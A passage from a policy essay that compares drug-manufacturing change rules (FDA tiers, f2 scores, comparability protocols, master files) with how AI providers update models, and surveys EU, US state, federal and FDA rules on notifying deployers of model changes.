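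The f2 score doesn't distinguish tablets that dissolve too fast from tablets that dissolve too slowly. It also compares averages, so a new batch in which some tablets dissolve quickly and others hardly at all could match a consistent old batch. Regulators let a maker use f2 in this way only if the variation among individual tablets is within set limits. Average accuracy on a model benchmark can similarly hide negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

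A series of acceptable changes can also add up to an unacceptable one. If a maker changes its process three times and each change slows dissolution by another 5 points, each new version scores about 65 against the one before. But the third version is 15 points slower than the original and scores about 41 against it, which clearly fails. When certain changes to a generic drug require a new study of how the body absorbs it, FDA recommends comparing the drug with the reference drug, usually the brand-name original, instead of with its own previous version. A deployer could likewise compare each new model's results with those it recorded at launch.

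A good test result does not by itself move a change into a lower tier. FDA explains that changes to some manufacturing processes can have substantial potential for harm even if the finished drug meets its specification, the approved list of tests and limits. A change to the way a maker sterilises an injection is major partly because a handful of contaminated vials could escape testing. If the maker finds that a change has an adverse effect, however, the tier rises, and FDA recommends a prior-approval supplement whatever the change's usual category. For example, if a process change creates a new breakdown product, FDA wants to review the change before patients get the drug, even if the maker's own studies raise no safety concern about the substance.

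Providers could adopt this asymmetry. If changes like Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies had a record of causing problems, then under a rule like FDA's, weeks of clean tests would not have been enough to put that limit in the lowest tier.

### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A maker can, however, qualify for a lower tier by committing to its tests before it makes the change. FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) defines a comparability protocol as a comprehensive plan, written in advance, for assessing the effect of a proposed change. The protocol sets out the tests, the studies and the results that would count as a pass. FDA must approve it, either in the original application or through a prior-approval supplement. A later change that meets the approved criteria can then go through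 a lower tier.

A drug maker might expect to add a second supplier of its active ingredient. *Comparability protocols* (Eglovitch, 2022) reported that the 2022 guidance allows protocols for such a change. The maker could propose a limit for each impurity and a minimum f2 score, and get the FDA's agreement while its current supplier is still delivering. If the new ingredient meets these criteria, the maker may be able to start using it 30 days after filing, or sooner, instead of waiting for approval. The maker loses that option if the ingredient fails.

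The main advantage is that nobody can pick the tests after seeing the results. A provider and its larger customers could agree beforehand on which cases to test. Chen and colleagues and their critics disagreed about this when assessing GPT-4. The bank, for instance, might accept a week's notice of an update that passed an agreed set of document-reading tests, but insist on a month if it failed.

FDA already accepts something similar for medical software. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators could learn from FDA, describes predetermined change control plans, which let a developer adapt approved software within agreed limits without seeking approval again. A new use for the software still needs new approval.

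### The European tiers and "established conditions"

The European Union also grades changes to medicines, which it calls variations. A Type IA variation has minimal or no impact, and the company can make it and report it afterwards, in most cases within a year. For a Type IB variation, the company notifies the regulator and waits 30 days. A Type II variation could significantly affect the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, and needs approval first. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) simplifies the EU and UK systems to two groups, minor changes that need notification and major ones that need approval.

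The EU's Type IB variation looks much like a CBE-30, except that the company can treat the variation as accepted if the regulator does not object within the 30 days. Under a CBE-30, FDA can still disapprove the change later.

In the EU, a variation that the rules do not classify is normally Type IB, the middle tier, unless the company or the regulator has reason to treat it as major. A similar default would be useful for AI, where providers often invent new ways of altering a model. A provider could not then treat an unfamiliar kind of change as trivial just because no list mentioned it.

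Before grading a change by its seriousness, a regulator has to decide which details of a drug application matter enough that changes to them must be reported. An application can run to thousands of pages, and it may be unclear which details bind the maker. ICH Q12, a guideline from the international council through which regulators and the industry harmonise drug standards, addresses this by identifying "established conditions", the details necessary to assure the product's quality. A maker must report a change to an established condition, at a tier that reflects the risk, but can manage other changes under its own quality system. The temperature at which a tablet's coating dries might be an established condition if it affects how the drug is released, while the brand of the thermometer would probably not be. According to Eglovitch, FDA built the principles of ICH Q12 into its 2022 guidance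 on comparability protocols.

A provider could draw up such a list for each snapshot. It might include the weights, their numerical precision, the system prompt, the safety classifiers and the default reasoning effort. Deployers would then know what the provider had promised to keep constant under that snapshot's name, which is often unclear now. But the provider would need to revise the list as it learned from failures such as the one that followed Anthropic's load-balancing change.

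### When a supplier changes an ingredient

Section 314.70 governs what a drug maker tells its regulator. A deployer is more like a drug maker that buys its active ingredient from another company and depends on a process it cannot see.

An ingredient supplier often wants to keep its process secret, even from customers. It can put the details in a drug master file, a confidential submission to FDA, and give each customer a letter that authorises FDA to consult the file when it reviews that customer's drug. FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), a guideline for suppliers, explains that FDA never approves or disapproves the file and reads it only when an application relies on it. If FDA's reviewers find a deficiency, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only the general subject of the problem.

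The customer also needs to know when the process changes. Under 21 CFR 314.420(c) (reproduced by FindLaw), a supplier that adds, changes or deletes any information in its master file must notify in writing each person authorised to refer to that information. The file must contain a complete list of those people, so the supplier has a record of whom to notify.

The regulation does not specify how early the notice must come. The non-binding 1989 guideline recommends sending it "well before making the change", so that customers can amend their own applications. The guideline also covers only "pertinent" changes, while the regulation covers "any" change, so the guideline leaves the supplier more discretion.

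Under this rule, each customer assesses what a supplier's change means for its own drug and files whatever section 314.70 requires, so the supplier does not have to sort its changes into tiers. If a supplier starts grinding an ingredient more finely, a company that makes inhalers could need prior approval, because particle size helps determine how much of the drug reaches the lungs. The change might hardly matter for a company that dissolves the same powder completely to make a syrup.

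FDA applied similar reasoning in its 2004 rule. When the United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes official standards for medicines, relaxes a limit or drops a test, a maker that wants to follow the new standard must file a CBE-30, even though FDA and the public can comment on the standard before it takes effect. FDA explained in the Federal Register that this general review does not cover how the change affects each drug.

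Language models present the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one. The 2023 update to GPT-3.5 Turbo improved results on some prompts and worsened them on others, so OpenAI could not have chosen one tier that was right for every customer. It could have told all of them that the model was changing and roughly how, and left each to judge the effect on its own product. Under a master-file rule for models, the provider would tell the bank that it was replacing the image encoder, without explaining how the new one worked, and the bank would rerun its payslip tests.

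The bank would still be worse off than a drug maker in one respect. FDA can read the supplier's confidential file and check the supplier's claims. The bank would have to trust the provider's description unless a regulator or auditor had similar access to the provider's records.

For some products, FDA does not think notice from a supplier is enough. Biological medicines, such as antibodies and vaccines, are often large, complicated molecules made by living cells, and small changes in how they are made can alter them. In *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* (2024), FDA confirmed that companies seeking a licence for such a medicine generally cannot rely on someone else's master file for information about the drug substance, because it is generally impractical for a company to confirm the substance's quality without complete knowledge of the manufacturing process and control over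 it. FDA rejected several companies' requests for case-by-case exceptions, but it exempted some older products to avoid shortages and allowed master files for the non-biological parts of combination products. It also still allows master files in clinical trials, where few patients are exposed and doctors watch them closely.

A large language model seems more like a biological medicine than a simple chemical. Its developers cannot fully characterise it by testing, and small changes in how they train or serve it can have unexpected effects. FDA's reasoning would therefore count against relying on notice alone in the most dangerous uses. A hospital might need to run a copy of the weights itself, or have a contract that lets it control when its version changes. For a document checker whose output is reviewed by clerks, notice may well be enough, much as FDA accepts master files while exposure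 is limited and monitored.

### Supplier agreements for medical devices

Medical device makers handle supplier changes through purchasing agreements. Clause 7.4.2 of ISO 13485, the industry's international quality standard, requires a device maker's purchasing information to include, as applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will notify the device maker before making any change that affects the purchased product's ability to meet the specified purchase requirements. The FDA's quality rules for devices have incorporated the standard since 2 February 2026. The previous US rule also called for such agreements, but only "where possible".

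This duty differs from the master-file rule in two ways. It falls on the buyer, who has to obtain the agreement, and it covers only changes that affect what the buyer has specified. The second difference matters a good deal for AI because a provider can alter its system layer every day, while an ingredient supplier may alter its process a few times a year. A bank that received a letter about each alteration would soon stop reading them. If the bank put its requirements in writing, the provider would need to notify it only of updates that affected those requirements. For example, if the bank had specified JSON with no surrounding text, an update that added a friendly opening sentence would clearly require notice.

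The filter works only for requirements that the supplier can check. A provider can test whether replies are valid JSON, but to test whether a model reads payslips correctly, it would need payslips from the bank, which privacy law may prevent the bank from sharing. The bank could supply invented payslips instead, but these might lack the oddities that cause problems in real ones.

### How far the comparison holds

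The drug rules assume an approved product. FDA has reviewed the original tablet, so a maker can ask what has changed since then and whether the change matters. Neither the United States nor the EU requires approval before a general-purpose model is released. The provider's launch tests could serve as a baseline, but the provider does not need anyone outside the company to accept them as good enough, so a new version could match the baseline and still be poor.

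A drug also has a specification, which a laboratory can check by measuring how much of the ingredient a tablet contains, and a label that names the conditions it treats. A general-purpose model has no agreed equivalent of strength or purity, and its customers use it for purposes that the provider never considered. Benchmarks are only a partial substitute. An f2 score is informative because researchers have studied the relationship between how a tablet dissolves and how the body absorbs the drug. Nobody has shown that a model's score on a general test of document reading predicts its error rate on one bank's payslips. Specialised products such as OpenAI's healthcare configurations are somewhat closer to medicines, because they have a stated purpose against which a regulator could test a change.

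The Ada Lovelace Institute recognises these difficulties but still favours borrowing from FDA. In a study based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, it compares foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) mainly with Class III medical devices, FDA's highest-risk class. It finds that the models are at least as complex as these devices and more novel. It also acknowledges that FDA mostly judges safety and effectiveness in narrow settings, and that experts do not yet agree on where the risks of foundation models arise or how they spread.

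The Ada Lovelace Institute would supply the missing baseline by having regulators approve foundation models before release. At first, developers would mainly have to be transparent and provide exploratory evidence, and regulators would set firmer requirements as they learned more. Developers and deployers would also document planned and foreseeable modifications and share this information along the supply chain. A substantial modification outside the plan would trigger further checks, such as an independent audit or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The institute warns that companies may under-report changes to avoid costs, and points to aviation, where some have under-reported changes to avoid retraining people. An AI provider would be similarly tempted if a higher tier delayed its launch.

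Williams and colleagues apply the comparison more cautiously, to businesses that modify someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, and not to a provider's own updates. Such a business might have to show that its modified model meets safety benchmarks as well as the original does, much as a generic drug maker shows that its product is equivalent to the brand-name drug. Williams and colleagues also suggest that major modifications might warrant re-approval, but only if foundation models needed approval in the first place. That condition seems right. Without an initial approval, a prior-approval tier for updates would let a provider release an entirely new model freely but require permission to improve an old one.

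The deployer has much of what the provider lacks. The bank uses the model for one purpose, and its launch tests supply a specification and a baseline, even if no regulator has approved them. The comparison with drugs therefore works better when the deployer grades the change for its own product, as a drug maker does after a notice from its supplier, than when the provider assigns one grade for all deployers. Deployers could still use the provider's tiers to decide which notices to read first. The tiers would also matter for dangers that the bank cannot test for, such as a new version giving more help to people writing malware.

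Drugs and AI models also differ in timing. A drug maker can keep samples of the old tablet for comparison and sell its remaining stock while it waits for FDA, but a deployer can compare two versions of a model only while the provider serves both. A provider can often undo a bad update within hours, whereas a tablet can't be recalled once a patient has swallowed it. This weakens the case for making providers wait for permission, although restoring the old model would not reverse a loan refusal that the bank had already made. The drug rules' waiting periods also suit products that stay on the market for years. The name of the vision model that DeepSeek retired in September was in use for less time than a 30-day wait.

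## What the law now requires when a model changes

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require providers to keep documentation current and to report on the dangers of their most capable models. They do not entitle the bank to advance notice when a provider changes the model behind the document checker.

Two developments in 2026 came closer to requiring notice of model changes. In July the EU strengthened a rule that, from December 2027, will require some model suppliers to sign written agreements with the companies that build on their models. In August the FDA suggested, for discussion only, a file in which model developers could commit to telling medical device makers about updates.

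### Documentation for companies that build on a model

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models separately from AI systems, the products that companies build with them. The bank's checker is a system, and Article 53(1)(b) covers the model inside it. The article requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that integrate the model. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

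*Annex XII* of the European Union's AI Act sets the minimum contents of the documentation that providers must give to businesses building on their models. These include the model's intended tasks, release date, acceptable use policy, input and output formats, the data used to develop it, and the versions of related software. Test results are not on the list because they belong in a separate technical file that regulators can request. The documentation must still give businesses a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a provider could not properly leave out a serious weakness it knew about.

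But a model can get worse at the bank's task while these documents stay accurate. Suppose a new version misreads payslips from one large payroll company. The intended tasks, formats and use policy haven't changed, and the provider has never seen the payslips. The provider could comply by changing only the version number and date.

The Act also sets no deadline for getting revised documentation to the bank. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is a little more specific. Signatories commit to updating their documentation to reflect relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and to keeping the earlier documentation until ten years after the model's release. They also commit to publishing a contact address for companies that build on the model and to answering those companies' requests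 for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

This helps a deployer that already suspects a change. If the clerks' flags jumped on a Monday, the bank could ask the provider about it and might get an answer two weeks later, though the provider could withhold trade secrets. An auditor could use the archive to see how the provider described an old version, but could not rerun that version, because the provider only has to keep the documents.

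In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, removed that power on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect.

It is unclear how far the documentation duty covers the system layer. Annex XII mentions software outside the model, but mainly to explain how the model works with it. If a provider tightened a safety classifier and it began to block passport photographs, the provider could argue that the model had not changed. The bank could reply that the documentation no longer described the limitations of the model it was paying for. The bank's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the provider's is closer to its wording.

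Providers also test unreleased versions on real users. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes tests in which a provider sends randomly selected users to an updated model and compares its results with those of the current one. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing "in real-world conditions". It provides a regulated procedure for such tests of high-risk systems but has no equivalent for general-purpose models, so it is uncertain when the full duties begin for a version that only some customers receive.

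### A compute threshold for other companies' changes

The EU has a numerical test for large modifications, but it does not apply to a provider's own updates. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. A bank that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand payslips would use far less. Even a company that passed the threshold would have to document only its modification.

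According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the threshold covers only downstream companies. A model that its original provider develops further is still legally the same model, so the provider's duties continue through every update. A very large update does not trigger a new set of duties merely because of its size.

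Applying the same compute threshold to providers would miss many of the updates that hurt deployers, because the compute used to make a change can have little to do with how much the outputs differ. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies, for example, required no training.

### Safety reports for the most capable models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, written with about 5 to 15 companies in mind, sets out one way to meet these duties. For each model, the provider writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

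The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds in some material way. The chapter's examples include further training after release, access to additional tools and more computation for each answer, so changes to the system layer can count. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

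This is the current European rule closest to FDA's treatment of major drug changes, since the provider has to do the safety work first. But the AI Office does not have to approve the change and may not see the report until after the model's release, whereas a drug maker using a CBE-30 must file a month before distribution. The provider has five business days to give the AI Office access to the report, so it could complete its update on a Friday, release the changed model on Monday and provide access at the end of that week. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days.

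The chapter also requires an updated report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models. This could catch a series of small changes that the provider had considered immaterial individually. Exceptions include models whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed and models that the provider will surpass with a more capable release within a month.

The bank does not receive these reports. The Code provides for public summaries only where necessary, and the reports cover large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A change like the one Anthropic made when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort would rarely undermine a safety case, since a model that thinks less is usually less able to cause a catastrophe. A provider could therefore follow the safety chapter in full and never report the update that broke the checker.

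### When an update affects a high-risk system

The Act imposes stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring or judging whether people can repay loans. The bank's checker only extracts facts and flags mismatches, so it may fall under an exemption for preparatory tasks. If the bank expanded it to score each applicant's ability to repay, the system would become high-risk and the bank would become its "provider" under the Act, even though another company developed the model. CERRE reaches the same conclusion, under Article 25(1)(c), about a company that builds a recruiting tool on a rented general-purpose system.

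Before using the scorer, the bank would have to carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The July amendments did not change either provision.

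This definition applies to changes in the whole system. CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including revised system prompts, new tools and reconfigured filters. It also considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a job-screening product with a newer version, significantly affecting the product's accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated.

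The bank therefore has a reason to plan for model updates from the start. Its assessment could allow any successor model whose results on 5,000 past applications stay within a set margin, with separate limits for younger and older applicants. This resembles a drug maker's comparability protocol. But the bank can run the test only if it knows the model has changed and can still choose whether to adopt the new version. An unannounced update to the provider's router could move the scorer outside the plan before the bank had tested it.

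Another difficulty is that a change plan agreed for one product does not protect the products that depend on it. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates patients' risks before surgery, and a second uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its change plan allows, and accuracy improves for the elderly. A given risk score now refers to a different group of patients, so the second system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Yet neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

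The EU's July amendments postponed most of these requirements. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring and hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

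A model update could end that exemption, which would be expensive for the bank. If the bank launched its scorer in mid-2027 and the provider retired the underlying model a year later, the replacement might count as a significant design change, and the bank would then have to meet the full requirements. The amending regulation refers to "any significant change" to the design and does not distinguish changes the bank chose from changes its supplier made. A bank relying on the exemption would want notice of a replacement well in advance and, if the provider considered the design unchanged, written confirmation of that.

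### Agreements between suppliers and high-risk systems

Article 25 of the Act deals with companies that share responsibility for a high-risk system and is the obvious place for a duty to announce changes. In June 2026, CERRE found the Act "largely silent" on how such companies should notify each other of modifications. The amendments that the European Parliament and the Council adopted the following month rewrote two paragraphs of Article 25 but did not set out how companies should give this notice.

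The amendments made one paragraph, Article 25(4), more useful to deployers. It already required the company responsible for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its tools, services and components. The new text also names suppliers of an "AI model", which removes most of the doubt about whether it covers companies such as OpenAI or Google. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply with the Act. A breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

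The bank could make a good argument that this information includes notice of updates, because it must reassess the scorer after a substantial modification and cannot decide whether one has occurred if the provider does not tell it that the model has changed. But Article 25(4) does not mention updates or a notice period, so a provider might offer a public change log and argue that this was enough. Article 25(4) will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, and it would not cover the bank's present checker if the checker is not high-risk.

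Article 25(2) requires the original provider of an AI system to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one, including by explaining known failures and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that Article 25(4) has no matching exception, so a company that forbids high-risk uses might still owe assistance as a supplier. The amendments kept this difference.

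Under Article 25(1)(b), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. Read literally, this could cover a model provider whose update substantially altered the bank's scorer, although the provision seems aimed at companies that deliberately rework someone else's product. A model provider facing that risk might prefer to announce its updates and let the bank decide when to adopt them.

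In June the AI Office was preparing guidance on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies. CERRE wants the guidance to clarify who must notify whom and to keep routine updates outside the rules for substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to CERRE's series, and they would benefit from a narrow reading of those rules. CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The text of the articles supports its finding about notice.

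### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report on their websites when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

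The developer can wait until it releases the model to publish the report, so the bank could learn of the change on the day it happens. The developer does not have to compare the new version with the old one or contact customers. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", as critics have noted, and leaves each large developer to describe its own test in a published safety framework. The report requirement applies to modified models, and it is unclear whether changing only a filter or router counts as modifying the model.

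New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, requires a public report with the release of a new or substantially modified model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, but not a run of misread payslips.

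A federal bill would give deployers a better record of past changes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Don Beyer introduced in March, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write disclosure rules for large foundation models. Companies would have to provide "an overview of past edits" to each model, its version and release date, and its results on public or industry benchmarks. The Commission would decide which details to publish and which to keep confidential.

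This would amount to a legally required change log, which could cover system prompts and classifiers if the Commission defined "edits" broadly enough. A separate provision would require companies that build their own models on someone else's, including through an API, to link to the original developer's disclosures and report any significant changes they had made. That provision would not require the original developer to warn these companies before updating its model.

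Companies might not have to comply with the bill until about 15 months after enactment, because the Commission would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Medical devices that use someone else's model

FDA has confronted the supplier's side of the problem more directly. For example, a device maker might use a rented language model to build software that reads a patient's description of symptoms and advises how soon to see a doctor, and then obtain FDA's authorisation for it. If the maker later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally needs to make a new submission to FDA first.

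A predetermined change control plan can let the maker skip that submission. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks. FDA reviews it along with the device. The maker of the symptom software might get permission to adopt newer snapshots as long as, on 2,000 test cases, they missed no more emergencies than the current snapshot. It would test each new snapshot the provider released, and keep the current one if the new one failed.

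Such a plan works as long as the software's maker controls when the model changes. But a provider could change a safety classifier without changing the pinned snapshot, and the classifier could begin to block descriptions of self-harm. The software might then give no advice to some of the patients who most urgently needed it. The plan could require new tests after such a change, but the maker would first have to know about the change.

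FDA took up this problem on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In Question 24, the agency asks how device makers should detect changes to models that other companies supply. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, discusses change control plans as one way to manage these changes. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Hall Render, explains that device makers often lack information about the third-party models they use.

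One possible remedy in the paper is a Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer could voluntarily give FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. Innolitics, which builds regulated medical software, says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* that the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and what FDA calls "update notification commitments".

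The idea resembles the master files that drug suppliers use, as a lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out. The duty to announce changes would be weaker, though, because a model developer could choose whether to file and, apparently, how much notice to promise. A developer that earned little from medical devices might not file.

The device maker would still have most of the responsibility. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not authorise a model for any medical use, and that makers would have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. Even so, a promise to announce updates could help considerably. The maker of the symptom software could schedule its tests around the announced date and ask the provider to keep the old version running until the tests were finished.

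FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. For this monitoring, Innolitics lists repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sample answers and software that detects performance drift. Covington (2026), another law firm, explains that the paper grades risk by how strongly a device directs its user towards an action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that drafts notes for a doctor to check could therefore rely more on monitoring than one that tells patients to stay at home.

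Monitoring can reveal unannounced changes, but how quickly depends on how often the maker tests. If the maker ran its benchmark on the first of each month, a fault that appeared on the 2nd could affect patients for four weeks. A fault that lasted only a few days, as Anthropic's text-corruption bug did on some models in 2025, might start and end between tests. With notice from the provider, the maker would know when to run an extra test, but it would still need monitoring to catch faults the provider had missed.

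None of this is policy yet. FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. The paper contains 26 questions for the public (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026.

### The gap in each regime

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Regime and status | What triggers the duty | Who is told, and when | Are system-layer changes covered? | Gap for deployers |
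|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII, in force | Documentation goes out of date | Companies that integrate the model, with no fixed deadline | Unclear | No advance notice or required comparison of versions |
| EU Code, transparency chapter, voluntary | A relevant change or a request for information | Companies that integrate the model, within 14 days of a request for further information | Unclear | The deployer must suspect a change and ask |
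| EU Code, safety chapter, voluntary | A change that materially undermines the safety case | AI Office, normally within five business days of the updated report | Some, including new tools | Ordinary loss of performance rarely counts |
| EU one-third guideline, in use | Another company's large modification of a model | That company takes on duties for its modification | No | Does not apply to a provider's own updates |
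| EU substantial modification, effective from December 2027 or August 2028 | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or purpose | No notice to the deployer, which must reassess its own system | Yes | The deployer may not know that the model changed |
| EU Article 25(4), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supply of a model for a high-risk system | The company responsible for that system, as the agreement provides | If the agreement includes them | No explicit duty to announce updates |
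| California SB 53, in force | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, by the time of release | Not clearly | The report can appear on release day |
| New York RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | Similar to California | The public, by the time of release | Not clearly | Same as California |
| US federal bill, not law | Rules that the Federal Trade Commission would write | The Commission and the public | Depends on the rules | A record of past changes only |
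| FDA change control plans, in use | Changes that the device maker planned | FDA, when it reviews the plan | If the plan includes them | The model provider need not tell the device maker |
| FDA master files for models, under discussion | A developer's decision to file | FDA, and device makers if the developer commits to it | Undecided | Voluntary, and limited to medical devices |

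## Which changes should count as major

Terms such as "substantially modified" in California's SB 53 and "relevant" changes in the EU's Code of Practice are too vague for a tiered notice duty. Providers would need a test they could apply to every update.

A provider could grade an update by the part it changed, the computing power used in training, how much the model's behaviour changed, or what deployers use the model for. Williams and colleagues assessed similar criteria for businesses that modify other companies' models. They wanted a criterion to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and narrow enough to exclude harmless changes. None of the four criteria does well on all of these requirements.

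### Grading by the part changed

A regulator or industry body could list the parts of a served model and assign each a tier. For instance, a change to the weights might get a high tier and a change to the search index a low one. The provider always knows which part it edited, so it can assign the tier before running any tests. This approach also covers updates that involve no training, such as a stricter safety classifier.

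Afdideh and colleagues offer a vocabulary for such a list, describing each technique by what it changes, why, what data it needs, how long the effect lasts, how much of the model it alters and which kinds of model it suits. A provider using these headings would have to say more than that it had fine-tuned the model. It might have to state, for example, that it had trained a small add-on module on labelled documents to improve how the model reads forms, and that the change was permanent.

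But providers can't judge the size of a change's effect just from which part of the system changed. Fixing a typo in a system prompt and rewriting the whole prompt both change the same part. Williams and colleagues consider the type of modification a fairly good guide to some risks when it involves safety features, but an unreliable one otherwise. They also warn that engineers may develop techniques that no list of changes covers.

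Some changes look safe enough to exempt. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives examples such as storing the weights in a different format or running the model on different chips, provided the outputs stay the same. A provider would have to check the outputs, since they can change unintentionally. In 2025, a compiler bug at Anthropic affected the step in which the model selects each piece of text.

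The same study does not count better prompts, new tools or different sampling methods as changes to the model. That makes sense for its purpose of helping to decide when a modified model becomes a new one under the AI Act. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) objects that proposals of this kind measure a modification without first defining the model. A notice duty can largely avoid this problem by covering the whole service the deployer receives.

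### Grading by training compute

The provider can calculate training compute from its own records, and an auditor could check the figure, but a deployer cannot find it out. Williams and colleagues expect a compute threshold to catch large gains in capability. They suggest starting with a high threshold, such as 10% of the compute that brings an original model under regulation. If regulation began at 10²⁵ operations, a modification that used at least 10²⁴ would count.

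Many updates that matter to deployers would fall far below any such compute threshold. Afdideh and colleagues mention knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs. Both can change behaviour substantially with negligible compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute as not applicable to quantization, which rounds a model's weights. A new system prompt uses no training compute either.

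Compute is an especially poor measure of what a model loses in an update. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, and Williams and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards. The updates deployers most want to hear about may therefore require the least compute.

A threshold may also lead companies to optimise their models to stay under it without making them less dangerous, a warning that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes from other scholars. Williams and colleagues discuss an alternative, compute-equivalent gain, which estimates how much extra training the original model would have needed to improve its benchmark score by as much as the modification did. This would count improvements made with little compute, but they consider it difficult to measure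 and interpret, and it would still miss a drop in performance.

Training compute is most useful as a backstop to other criteria. A very large training run is a good reason to put an update in the highest tier, but an update shouldn't go in the lowest tier just because its training run was small.

### Grading by the change in behaviour

A provider can instead run the old and new versions on the same tests and compare the results. This works whatever caused the difference, including a change that nobody intended. Deployers can do it too, on their own cases, if they have access to both versions.

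Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to compare versions of a model. A capability profile scores each version's ability in a few broad domains, while an instance-level comparison checks the two versions' answers question by question. The researchers prefer profiles for deciding whether a model is legally new, because the law defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks and because instance-level results depend heavily on which questions the tester chose.

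That dependence helps the bank, because it can choose payslips. A profile could easily miss the bank's problem, because two versions with identical profiles can still get different questions wrong, and the bank's prompts and software depend on which questions a version gets wrong.

### What an average hides

Suppose the bank tests a new version on 1,000 past applications, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The new version fixes 50 of the old version's 100 errors, but it fails on 30 of the 900 applications (3.3%) that the old version handled correctly.

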